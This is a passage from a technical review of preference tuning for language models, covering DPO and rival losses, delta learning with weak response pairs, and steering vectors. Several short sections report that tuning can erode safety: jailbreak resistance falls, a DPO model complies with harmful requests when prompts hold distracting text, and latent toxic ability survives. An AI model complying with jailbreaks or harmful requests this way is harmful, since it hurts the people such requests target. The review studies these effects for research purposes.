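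In a second experiment, models trained on answers from an engineering forum had to answer cooking questions. DPO raised the score only slightly, from 60.1% with SFT to 61.5%. The models tended to explain cooking as an engineering problem, but the judge still rated these answers helpful. Under a second judge prompt that penalised answers in the wrong style for the forum, the DPO model lost 3.8 points, while DPO on pseudo-labelled cooking answers gained 3.5.

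DPO can also undo gains from SFT. SFT on a stronger model's safe replies, some of them about violence, brought Olmo 3 7B's share of safe responses to prompts on that subject to 95.6%. DPO on pairs with those safe replies as the chosen responses cut this to 63.1%. The share stayed above 95% with KTO and ORPO, and with DPO on Llama, so the failure depends on both the loss and the model. Razin and colleagues similarly found that training a model to prefer better refusals can make it refuse less.

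### Diversity

A judge that sees only one response per prompt cannot tell whether the model would write nearly the same thing every time. Karouzos and colleagues had each Llama model write 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles. They measured semantic diversity as one minus the average similarity between the summaries' embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning.

| Method | SFT and preferences from Reddit | SFT on news, preferences from Reddit | Pseudo-labelled news |
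|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

In the first column, DPO cuts diversity by almost half. In the second, it has no effect on diversity, but DPO apparently changed this model very little, since the win rate on news rose only from 54.9% to 56.8%. Adding a round of SFT on Reddit summaries before DPO raised the win rate to 65.6%, which suggests DPO works better when the starting model already writes like the responses in the pairs.

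The collapse in the third column cannot be due to DPO, because SFT alone has the same value. The models had copied the stronger model's style. About 10% of their summaries followed a template that opens with "The article discusses" and ends with what the article recommends. The rate was about the same for the stronger model, but only about 0.2% for human writers and models trained on Reddit summaries. Karouzos and colleagues credit online training with preserving diversity, which holds for the third column, but PPO has the lowest diversity in the first.

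Whether lower diversity is a drawback depends on the task. The DPO model trained on Reddit also contradicted itself less from one summary to the next, which is useful when a reader wants the facts. But lower diversity is a drawback for creative writing, and for later reinforcement learning because it can reduce coverage.

### Matching the claim to the test

Olmo 3.1 Instruct's length-controlled win rate rose sharply after DPO, which is good evidence that a model judge prefers the new answers for reasons beyond their length. People might not prefer them by as much, because headings, tone and confident wording may all contribute to the gain. The smaller gain on IFBench is better evidence of improved instruction following, though only for constraints a program can check. Most instructions, such as a request to explain something to a child, can't be checked that way.

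Claims about general helpfulness need human comparisons between similarly formatted answers, on subjects the preference data left out. Claims about diversity need several samples for each prompt. Crediting a gain to the pairwise objective requires a control trained with SFT on the chosen responses alone. In the news experiment, that control did better than DPO.

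## How response quality, contrast, prompts and the loss affect the gains

Karouzos and colleagues' news experiment suggests that good chosen responses can explain much of the apparent gain from comparison. Two studies examined this with the same starting model, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, and reached seemingly opposed conclusions. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) finds that pairs of weak responses can improve a stronger model if one response in each pair is clearly better than the other.

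### The case for better chosen responses

Pan and colleagues start by deriving the policy that minimises the DPO loss on a given dataset. Let π<sub>c</sub> be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and π<sub>r</sub> that of rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws from these distributions, the best policy is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

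Training raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. When beta is 1 and the reference model wrote the rejected responses, π<sub>ref</sub> and π<sub>r</sub> cancel, and the best policy matches the distribution of chosen responses. Pan and colleagues argue from this that the chosen responses limit how good the trained model can become.

They also analyse a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. Early in training, the gradient weight is close to one half for every pair. The gradient of a policy's log-probability, averaged over its own samples, is zero because the probabilities sum to one. The rejected responses therefore contribute nothing to the gradient on average, which leaves the SFT gradient on the chosen responses. As margins grow, another term appears that acts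 like a penalty on divergence from the reference model.

An experiment on UltraFeedback prompts supports this. A 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked five responses to each prompt, and Pan and colleagues trained on the top-ranked response in three ways. MMLU contains exam questions, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

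| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 8B after SFT) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| More SFT, on the best responses | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| Online DPO, best over the policy's own | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| Ordinary DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

Online DPO and SFT had almost the same results, as the theorem predicts. SFT on the best responses produced nearly all of ordinary DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2. But ordinary DPO scored three to five points higher than SFT on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA, so the comparison with a poor response did help on those benchmarks.

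Pan and colleagues varied either the chosen or the rejected responses while holding the other fixed, to separate their effects. In the next table, the gap is the difference between the average reward model scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and the last column is the average score on MMLU, IFEval, TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

| Chosen over rejected | Gap | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Other four |
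|---|---|---|---|
| Low over worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| Medium over worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| High over worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Best over worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best over low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best over medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best over high | 2.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best raises the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, but it also doubles the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Comparing "low over worst" with "best over low" is fairer because their gaps are similar. In that comparison, the better chosen responses still raise the score by 8.7 points.

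On the other four benchmarks, the quality of the chosen response and that of the rejected response matter about equally. Improving the chosen response adds 2.9 points, and lowering the rejected response from high quality to the worst adds about two. Chosen quality therefore dominates mainly on AlpacaEval 2, whose model judge may reward the style of the best responses as well as their content.

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses and replaced only the rejected ones. Widening the score gap between them from 1.9 to 3.5 raised AlpacaEval 2 results by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised them by 0.8. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap nearly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Pan and colleagues also give a larger estimate of the gap's effect, 3.0 to 4.6 points, from datasets whose chosen responses they describe as equal in quality.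 But the average scores of those responses differ by 0.6 and 1.4, so part of the estimated effect is due to the quality of the chosen responses.

### The case for the gap

Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or stronger, then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 57.8 before this training, 54.0 after SFT and 59.0 after DPO.

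According to the delta learning explanation, the difference between two responses gives the model a direction in which to improve, and the model can continue in that direction past the better response. The clearest evidence comes from an artificial experiment on the number of bold section headings per answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left the original average almost unchanged.

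The effect is much smaller for general quality. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and paired its answers with those of the 3-billion-parameter model. Training the 8B model with DPO to prefer its own answers raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on those answers lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but scores rose on most of the benchmarks, and the training data contained no answers better than the model's own greedy output.

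In the larger test, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data of Tülu 3. The original recipe uses responses from strong models, including some with over 70 billion parameters, and scoring them with GPT-4o costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from a smaller model in the same family, without using a judge.

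| DPO data for Tülu 3 8B | Chosen model's own average | Average after DPO | Chosen model's own IFEval | IFEval after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | – | 71.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 44.2 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 76.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 78.6 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 | – | 80.4 |

Averaged over 11 benchmarks, the best weak pairs matched the original data, although GPT-4o rated their chosen responses at 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the original ones. Not every chosen response was weak, since Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 on the mathematics benchmark MATH and Tülu only 31.2. The IFEval result is better evidence that weaker responses can improve a stronger model, because Tülu gained 7.3 points there from the responses of a model that scores 7.3 points below it.

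To measure how the gap affects performance, Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible combinations. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on the five-point scale. Performance after DPO rose with the average gap in scores until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data follow the same trend.

Pairs with chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B, which is much weaker than Tülu, improved Tülu less than the gap between the paired models would predict. When the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion one, Tülu became worse than it had been before DPO. The probabilities of both responses fell during these runs, and Geng and colleagues suggest that training was lowering the probability of rejected responses that were far better than Tülu's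 own.

Unlike DPO, SFT depended on the absolute quality of the responses. It helped only when they came from a model stronger than Tülu, and its gains grew with that model's strength. DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen still did better than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter one. However, Tülu had already been through SFT on strong responses, so it may have had less to gain from a second round.

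Relabelling the best weak pairs with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, close to the 63.4 from labels based on model size, and the two kinds of label agreed on 80.5% of pairs. When training started from OLMo 2 7B after SFT instead of Tülu, the weak pairs raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, while OLMo 2's own preference data raised it to 54.8. The result is therefore not limited to Tülu, but both starting models are of similar size and come from the same institute.

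### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of delta learning for logistic regression. A student and two teachers each classify inputs with a vector of weights, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the true one. Training makes the student prefer the labels of the better teacher to those of the worse. On average, each update adds a multiple of

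$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert \theta_c \rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert \theta_r \rVert}$$

where θ<sub>c</sub> and θ<sub>r</sub> are the weights of the better and the worse teacher. The better teacher's vector has more of the true direction in it, so some of that direction survives the subtraction, however bad both teachers are. The teachers' errors survive too. In many dimensions, these errors are nearly perpendicular to the student's own, so they seldom make its existing mistakes worse.

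If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, the theorem implies that at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. But the improvement may be tiny. If the three models' errors are exactly perpendicular, the student peaks at 80.2%. Training for about twice the time needed to reach that peak removes the gain, and training indefinitely leaves the student at 57%, below both teachers.

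The theorem uses a simplified loss whose gradient never shrinks, so it does not predict where a language model would peak. But it gives one reason more training on the same pairs can hurt. Barla and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they trained with DPO for many passes over UltraFeedback.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Pan and colleagues' formula for the best policy allows delta learning. Suppose every response is either good or bad, and the reference model writes a good one 80% of the time. The table shows the formula's results for four sources of pairs, with beta set to 1.

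| Good among chosen | Good among rejected | Good after ideal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 95% | 75% | 96% |
| 60% | 55% | 83% |
| 60% | 80% | 60% |

In the top row, both sources are worse than the reference model, but training still improves it, as Geng and colleagues found. The second row has the same 20-point gap but better responses on both sides, and the resulting policy is better, as Pan and colleagues found. With a small gap, the policy hardly changes. In the last row, the reference model writes the rejected responses, and the policy ends up no better than the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues emphasise this special case, but it does not show that the chosen responses always limit the policy.

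The experiments also agree about large gaps. Geng and colleagues found no benefit from widening the gap past about 0.55, and Pan and colleagues found little benefit from widening gaps that may already have been sufficient. The two studies measured gaps on scales that cannot be converted into each other, because one is a five-point rating by GPT-4o and the other is an unbounded reward model score.

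The two studies' results differ on whether chosen quality keeps mattering after it passes the level of the model in training. The gains level off there in Geng and colleagues' experiments but keep rising in Pan and colleagues', at least on AlpacaEval 2. However, Pan and colleagues do not compare their five quality levels with Tülu's own answers, so some of the rise may come from levels below Tülu's. The studies also vary quality differently. Geng and colleagues change the model that writes all the chosen responses, while Pan and colleagues select among several models' responses to each prompt.

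A model can sometimes get much better than its chosen responses. Tülu did so on IFEval and on AlpacaEval 2, where it reached 36.1 after training on responses from Qwen 2.5 3B, which scores 17.8. Pan and colleagues' results are still a good reason for developers to use better chosen responses if they can get them cheaply.

### When the gap is a difference in style

Training on a pair amplifies whatever consistently separates the two responses, as the bold headings showed. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that this is a serious weakness of taking all the pairs from two fixed models. Let *p*<sub>c</sub> be the share of the chosen model's responses that have some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, and *p*<sub>r</sub> the share for the rejected model. If the two models write independently, a classifier that looks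 only at this feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If 80% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones contain bullet points, this feature alone identifies the chosen response with 75% accuracy. More data from the same two models does not reduce that accuracy. A feature can also be informative within each subject when its overall shares are equal. For example, the larger model may box its answer more often in mathematics and less often elsewhere. These differences may cancel in the total, but a language model can still use them because it can tell which prompts are mathematical. Such differences tend to cancel when there are many generators and each writes both chosen and rejected responses, unless the better models also share a style, such as longer answers.

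Curci and colleagues tested this by keeping the prompts of a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B and replacing its responses. The original responses came from many models, and a language model judged them. Each set of replacements came from one large and one small model, with pairs drawn from the Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. The table shows the change, in percentage points, relative to OLMo 2 1B's post-SFT scores.

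| Source of pairs | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models with a judge | +7.8 | +4.5 | +0.6 | +6.3 | +4.8 |
| Two models, average over several pairings | −0.3 | +0.3 | −1.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

The original data also improved the average scores of all six other models tested, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. With pairs from Qwen 3 4B and 0.6B instead, three of these models got worse and the other three stayed level or gained much less.

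Two results support the explanation from style. Models trained on two-model data had higher implicit-reward accuracy and larger margins but lower benchmark scores, as one would expect if they were learning an easy shortcut. A classifier that saw only stylistic features could also separate chosen from rejected responses, very reliably in some domains. Unlike the replacements, the original data used a judge as well as more generators, so Curci and colleagues also tried adding generators without a judge. This recovered part of the lost performance for most of the models.

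The logistic regression model leads to the same conclusion. If the training pairs come from ten independent pairs of teachers, each with accuracies of 70% and 60%, instead of one pair, the useful part of the update stays the same while the teachers' errors partly cancel. The student from the earlier example then peaks at 81.7% instead of 80.2%.

It is unclear why two-model data worked so well for Geng and colleagues and so badly for Curci and colleagues. Both groups used prompts from the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 line of datasets, so the prompts are an unlikely cause. The generators differed, and so did most of the trained models, which were older or smaller than Tülu 3 8B. Curci and colleagues also used the length-normalised DPO loss and chose beta and the learning rate using separate benchmarks, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation. A developer can reasonably use model size to label pairs,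 but relying on just two models is risky.

### What the prompts bring out

Responses that differ in overall quality may not differ in the ability that matters. Geng and colleagues measured safety with six benchmarks, three for refusing harmful requests and three for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. DPO lowered Tülu's average score from 93.2 to 85.5 with the best weak pairs and to 87.3 with the original Tülu 3 pairs. Nearly all of the drop was in resistance to jailbreaks.

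One explanation Geng and colleagues give for the drop in Tülu's jailbreak score is that the model whose responses are preferred can be the less safe of the two. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.6 on the jailbreak benchmarks and the 1.5B model scores 71.1, so preferring the larger model's responses may have taught Tülu to comply with jailbreaks. This cannot explain the whole drop, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model (80.5 against 74.4), yet training on that pair still lowered Tülu's score from 90.1 to 82.0. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which were the same in all the datasets, contributed. If the two models differ in safety on only a few prompts, the pairs contain little information about safety.

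Pan and colleagues also used a second set of prompts, from the volunteer-written dataset Open Assistant 2. Comparing the results with those from UltraFeedback prompts suggests that prompts, or their number, can matter as much as the quality of the responses. Tülu reached 20.9 on AlpacaEval 2 with Open Assistant prompts and 33.0 with UltraFeedback prompts, although the average chosen score was −3.0 in both cases and the gap was smaller with UltraFeedback (3.5, compared with 5.0). IFEval fell from 74.3 to 72.3 with Open Assistant prompts and rose to 76.9 with UltraFeedback prompts.

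But the filtered UltraFeedback set has 41,633 prompts and the Open Assistant set only 4,603. Both runs made two passes over their data in batches of 32, which comes to about 2,600 updates for the larger set and fewer than 300 for the smaller one. The weaker result on the smaller set may be due to too little training. Scores from a reward model are also hard to compare between different prompts. Separating the effect of the prompts' content from that of their number would require training on equal-sized samples from both sets.

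### Mixing in the model's own responses

A developer can also keep an existing dataset and replace some responses with the model's own. Pan and colleagues had Tülu write eight responses to each prompt in 10% or 20% of the dataset and kept the one with the highest reward. If this response beat the existing chosen response, it became the chosen one and the old chosen response became the rejected one. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected response.

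When the chosen responses in the rest of the data were strong, replacing 10% of the data raised AlpacaEval 2 from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, but lowered TruthfulQA from 58.6 to 56.7. Replacing 20% gave almost the same results. When the chosen responses were weaker, the AlpacaEval gain was only 1.9 points. Even this may be too high, because the scores listed for the baseline match those of a dataset with slightly worse chosen responses.

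Besides changing the source of the text, the procedure guarantees that any new chosen response has a higher reward than the one it replaces, and it replaces poor rejected responses with better ones, so some of the gain could come from better selection. The model also wrote its responses only once, before training, so the experiment does not test the continual refreshing that Lanchantin and colleagues found so useful.

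### Olmo 3 as a worked case

Ettinger and colleagues used delta learning in a large project, the reasoning version of Olmo 3. They already had an SFT model trained on long reasoning traces from strong models, and further SFT on traces from Qwen 3 32B made it worse. They then used the Qwen 3 32B traces as the chosen responses and paired them with rejected responses from Qwen 3 0.6B, making the rejected side as weak as possible to widen the gap.

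The failed SFT run is a control for DPO's gains. It also complicates the rule that SFT helps when the responses come from a stronger model, because Qwen 3 32B scored higher than the Olmo SFT model on most of the benchmarks, yet training the Olmo model further to imitate it did not help. The next table shows the gains from DPO on the pairs for the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | Qwen 3 32B |
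|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 90.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 88.3 |
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 88.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 30.7 |

Of the 17 scores that Ettinger and colleagues list, 14 rose, and the average gain across all 17 was 2.0 points. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 points on average, though six of its scores fell, including MATH by two points. The larger gains in programming and competition mathematics far exceed the variation between runs, which is around half a point or less on those tests. Preference tuning therefore improved reasoning here, not just the judge's rating of the model's style.

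On PopQA and AlpacaEval 2, Olmo finished above Qwen 3 32B, the model that wrote its chosen responses, which is consistent with delta learning. But DPO lowered Olmo's score on IFEval, even though Qwen 3 32B does better there, at 86.5. A shortage of relevant prompts probably does not explain the drop, since about 23,000 of the DPO prompts contained precise instructions. However, the labels were based on model size, not on whether the responses followed those instructions, so some chosen responses may have violated them. Other differences between the two models' responses may also have affected training more than differences in how well they followed instructions.

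For the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly, the developers combined pairs labelled by model size with pairs ranked by a judge. Curci and colleagues note that the developers found the two kinds of data complementary. This fits the evidence on style, because a second source of pairs makes any one shortcut less reliable.

### How much the choice of loss matters

Geng and colleagues also trained Tülu with SimPO on their best weak pairs. They searched over two dataset sizes, four learning rates and four combinations of SimPO's own settings. The average benchmark score rose from 57.2 to 62.4 with SimPO and to 63.4 with DPO. Most of the difference comes from AlpacaEval 2, where DPO scored 36.1 and SimPO 28.4. The average gap on the other ten benchmarks is 0.3 points.

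With DPO as the loss, the same average ranged from 59.3 to 63.4 across pairs of small models and fell below 57.2 for some pairs of large models. In these experiments, the data mattered more than the choice between two losses. Searching over settings makes the comparison more credible than running each method once, because suitable values of beta differ widely between losses.

Comparing two losses on one dataset cannot show that losses are interchangeable in general. AuxDPO did better than plain DPO on the same MMLU-Pro pairs, and KTO and ORPO preserved safety training that DPO partly undid in Olmo 3 7B. Both cases involve something DPO handles badly, such as a policy that cannot express the preferences or a chosen response the model already generates.

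The loss and the quality gap may also interact. Geng and colleagues found that DPO could help little or even do harm when the responses in a pair were close in quality, whereas MixDPO made use of such pairs. Comparing losses only on pairs with a wide gap would not reveal this difference, because most methods should do well on those pairs.

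## What preference tuning changes inside the model

Preference tuning changes the hidden representations that produce a model's text. Some researchers have compared these representations before and after tuning and concluded that DPO mostly adds one fixed vector to them. That would be a much simpler change than the benchmark gains suggest.

### Probes, steering and ablation

A language model keeps a hidden representation for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Every component adds its output to the representation, and the model computes scores for possible next tokens from the final representation.

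A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether it is toxic, from a hidden representation. An accurate probe shows that the representation contains this information, but the model may not use it. Steering can test whether it does, by adding a fixed vector to the representation while the model generates text. If this changes what the model writes, the vector's direction has a causal effect. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, steering vectors commonly come from the weights of a trained probe or from the difference between the average activations for two behaviours.

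Researchers can also replace a single component's output with zeros (ablation) or with its output from another run (patching). If the preferred answer's score normally exceeds the alternative's by 3, but exceeds it by 5 when one attention head outputs zeros, then that head reduces the preferred answer's lead by 2.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used patching to study how steering vectors control refusals. The vectors mainly changed what later attention heads copied, not which positions they copied from. Freezing all the attention scores, which determine those positions, reduced steering performance by only 8.83% across three model families. A vector added in one layer therefore has much of its effect through computations in later layers.

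### The direction given by one pair of tokens

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, analyse steering with the same token scores that explained likelihood displacement, the inner product of the last hidden representation *h* and a token's output vector *e*<sub>y</sub>. When Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, subtract the log-probability of a rejected token from that of a chosen one, the softmax's normalising term cancels:

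$$\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi(y_r \mid x) = \langle h,\; e_{y_c} - e_{y_r} \rangle$$

The reference model's probabilities are constants, so the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to *h* is

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\, w\, (e_{y_c} - e_{y_r})$$

where *w* is the gradient weight. A step against this gradient moves *h* along the difference between the two output vectors.

The direction depends on both tokens. In the earlier invented vocabulary, preferring "No" to "Never" pushed *h* along (−1, −1). Preferring "No", at (2, 0), to "Yes", at (−2, 0), pushes it along (4, 0). The chosen word is the same, but the cosine between the two directions is −0.71, so they partly oppose each other. Jafari and colleagues stress that the identity does not give a common direction when the token pair varies.

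For whole responses, the identity holds exactly only where the two texts first differ, which in the sourdough pair is the choice between "No" and "Sourdough". After that, each response continues from its own text, so the hidden representations differ and the normalising terms no longer cancel. DPO also changes *h* only indirectly, through weights that all prompts share, and the resulting shift for another prompt may point in a different direction. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether the direction is nearly fixed.

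### Evidence for one shared direction

MetaSteer cites *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that DPO shifts a model's hidden representations by nearly the same vector for every prompt. Raina and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two public preference datasets. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's last hidden representation from the tuned model's, then averaged these differences to get a shared vector. The cosine between a prompt's own shift and the shared vector was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. When they decomposed the shifts into perpendicular directions, the second-largest singular value was typically less than a tenth of the largest.

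Subtracting the shared vector from the tuned model's representations nearly restored the original behaviour, as measured by a model judge and by agreement with the preferences. The experiment compares one model before and after DPO, not competing methods, so there are no budgets to match.

The cosines are strong evidence of a large common component, but weaker evidence that little else changed. At a cosine of 0.94, the prompt-specific part of the shift is 36% as long as the shared part. If these prompt-specific parts were spread evenly over 14 or more directions, the second singular value would be less than a tenth of the first, as observed.

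The specific part may also account for most of the benefit. If DPO added the same vector *d* to every last hidden representation, the score of each token *y* would change by the same amount, ⟨*d*, *e*<sub>y</sub>⟩, in every context. With the invented vectors and a *d* of (1, 0), the odds of "No" against "Yes" would rise by a factor of 55 whatever the question. The model therefore could not learn to correct both a question it had wrongly answered "Yes" and one it had wrongly answered "No". Raina and colleagues allow the length of the shift to vary with the prompt, which removes some of this restriction, but the network then has to learn the right length for each prompt.

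The paper also uses *v*\* for two different vectors. In the derivation, it is the difference between two output vectors, while in the measurement, it is the average change in the hidden representation. The high cosines don't show whether that average change points along the difference between any particular pair of output vectors.

Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model how to behave but not what to believe. Their experiments measure representations and outputs but do not test belief separately from behaviour. They also cite a 2024 study in which safety tuning left harmless inputs almost unchanged and strongly diverted unsafe ones. That change depends on the prompt, so it is hard to reconcile with a shift that is the same for every prompt.

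Jafari and colleagues found that how well a single direction describes the change depends on the behaviour. MetaSteer trains small adapters in the attention layers with the DPO loss, on pairs that cover many different concepts. For 150 concepts and six models, they measured the cosine between the average shift the adapters caused and an ordinary steering vector for the same concept. The cosine was higher for broad changes, such as a different language or output format, than for changes in how an argument is framed or a discussion develops. They acknowledge that the shift could still follow some other fixed direction when the cosine is low. Because the comparison averages over prompts first, even a high cosine doesn't show that the shift has the same direction for every prompt.

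### Steering with vectors from preference pairs

If part of DPO's effect is a common shift, that part may be achievable without training the model. Contrastive activation addition runs a model on hundreds of preference pairs and averages the differences between the two sides' activations to get a steering vector. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), which keeps the model frozen and trains the vector with a preference loss.

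A 2025 method needs no training and as few as 100 preference pairs. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, cite results in which it matched or outperformed DPO on mathematical reasoning and code generation. It was also much faster than DPO, so the two methods did not have equal computing budgets. Both tasks have right or wrong answers, so the result is weak evidence about requests that call for a particular tone, length or structure.

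Adding a vector to a model's activations can also bring out unwanted effects of preference tuning. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines a model that, after DPO, complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains distracting text. Its vector is the difference between the SFT model's activations for a response written after DPO and for one written before. Adding this vector to the SFT model raised the rate of harmful responses to such prompts from near zero to 29%. When the activations for the post-DPO response came from the DPO model instead, the resulting vector was very similar but raised the rate only to 19%. The SFT model could evidently already produce these responses, since adding a single vector made them fairly common.

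Stronger steering makes desirable answers more likely but can make the model less accurate on unrelated questions. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a steering vector of length *r* multiplies the odds of a desirable answer by at least exp(2*kr*), where *k* is a constant for the model and question. Starting from 25% desirable answers, the guaranteed share is 71% when *kr* is 1 and 95% when it is 2. For unrelated questions, their upper bound on the probability of a correct answer falls in proportion to *r*² when *r* is small, so doubling the length of a small vector roughly quadruples the drop in the bound.

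The guarantee assumes that the steering shift separates desirable from undesirable answers in the last layer. The bound on unrelated questions assumes that the shift is random with respect to their correct and incorrect answers. In experiments on harmful and racist behaviour, Wolf and colleagues found trends that matched both results, using general knowledge and coding questions to measure the loss of other abilities. Raina and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they steered a model along a preference direction. Alignment scores first improved, then levelled off while the responses became less relevant to the prompts. Researchers who test only the target task can therefore miss the harm that a small vector does to other abilities.

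### Toxicity and components that oppose the preference

Preference tuning can reduce an unwanted behaviour without removing the underlying ability. The standard example is a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues of how DPO makes a language model less toxic. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, the tuning can bypass abilities learned in pretraining, so the model keeps the ability to produce toxic text but avoids the computations that lead to it. This matters for safety because the behaviour can return if later training or an intervention undoes the bypass.

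Zhang and colleagues extend this account by mapping which components support or oppose a preference. One of their tasks, ConFiQA, gives a model a document that contradicts what it learned in pretraining and asks a question that the model should answer from the document. They set the attention output of Llama 3 8B to zero one layer at a time and measured how much the lead of the document's answer over the alternative changed.

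Before DPO, 283 of 300 questions had at least one layer that raised the lead of the document's answer by more than 0.5 and another that lowered it by more than 0.5. DPO changed the layers' average effects on the lead by a mean of 1.00, and 8 of the 32 layers switched from raising it on average to lowering it, or the reverse. After DPO, 11 layers still lowered the lead on average, and for 8 of these the effect was clearly different from zero.

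DPO altered how layers throughout the network affected the answer, which doesn't fit the picture of a model that is unchanged except for a small addition at the end. It did not remove the opposition between components. The exact effect sizes are uncertain because zeroing a whole layer's attention output gives later layers inputs that never occur in normal use. How often components conflict also varies by task. On film reviews, only 28 of 300 inputs had effects in both directions, although the threshold there was in different units.

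### Small controllers compared with DPO

Zhang and colleagues then used the map to choose where to intervene. Their method, CAST, freezes the model and trains controllers that change the outputs of a few attention heads. A controller is either a constant vector or a small matrix whose output depends on the current activations, and it has between 256 and 16,384 parameters in total. It is trained on preference pairs with a loss of the same form as DPO's, so CAST and DPO differ mainly in which parameters they train.

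The table compares CAST with published DPO models and with BiPO and LoReFT, two other methods that keep the original weights frozen. On ConFiQA, an answer can contain the document's answer or consist only of it. For Reddit post summaries, the figures are win rates against human-written summaries.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, contains answer | Llama 3 8B, answer only | Qwen2 7B, contains answer | Qwen2 7B, answer only | GPT-J 6B, summaries | LION-Llama 3 8B, summaries |
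|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4% | 3.7% | 39.3% | 0.2% | 44.4% | 71.4% |
| DPO | 88.9% | 44.0% | 79.3% | 3.9% | 62.1% | 84.7% |
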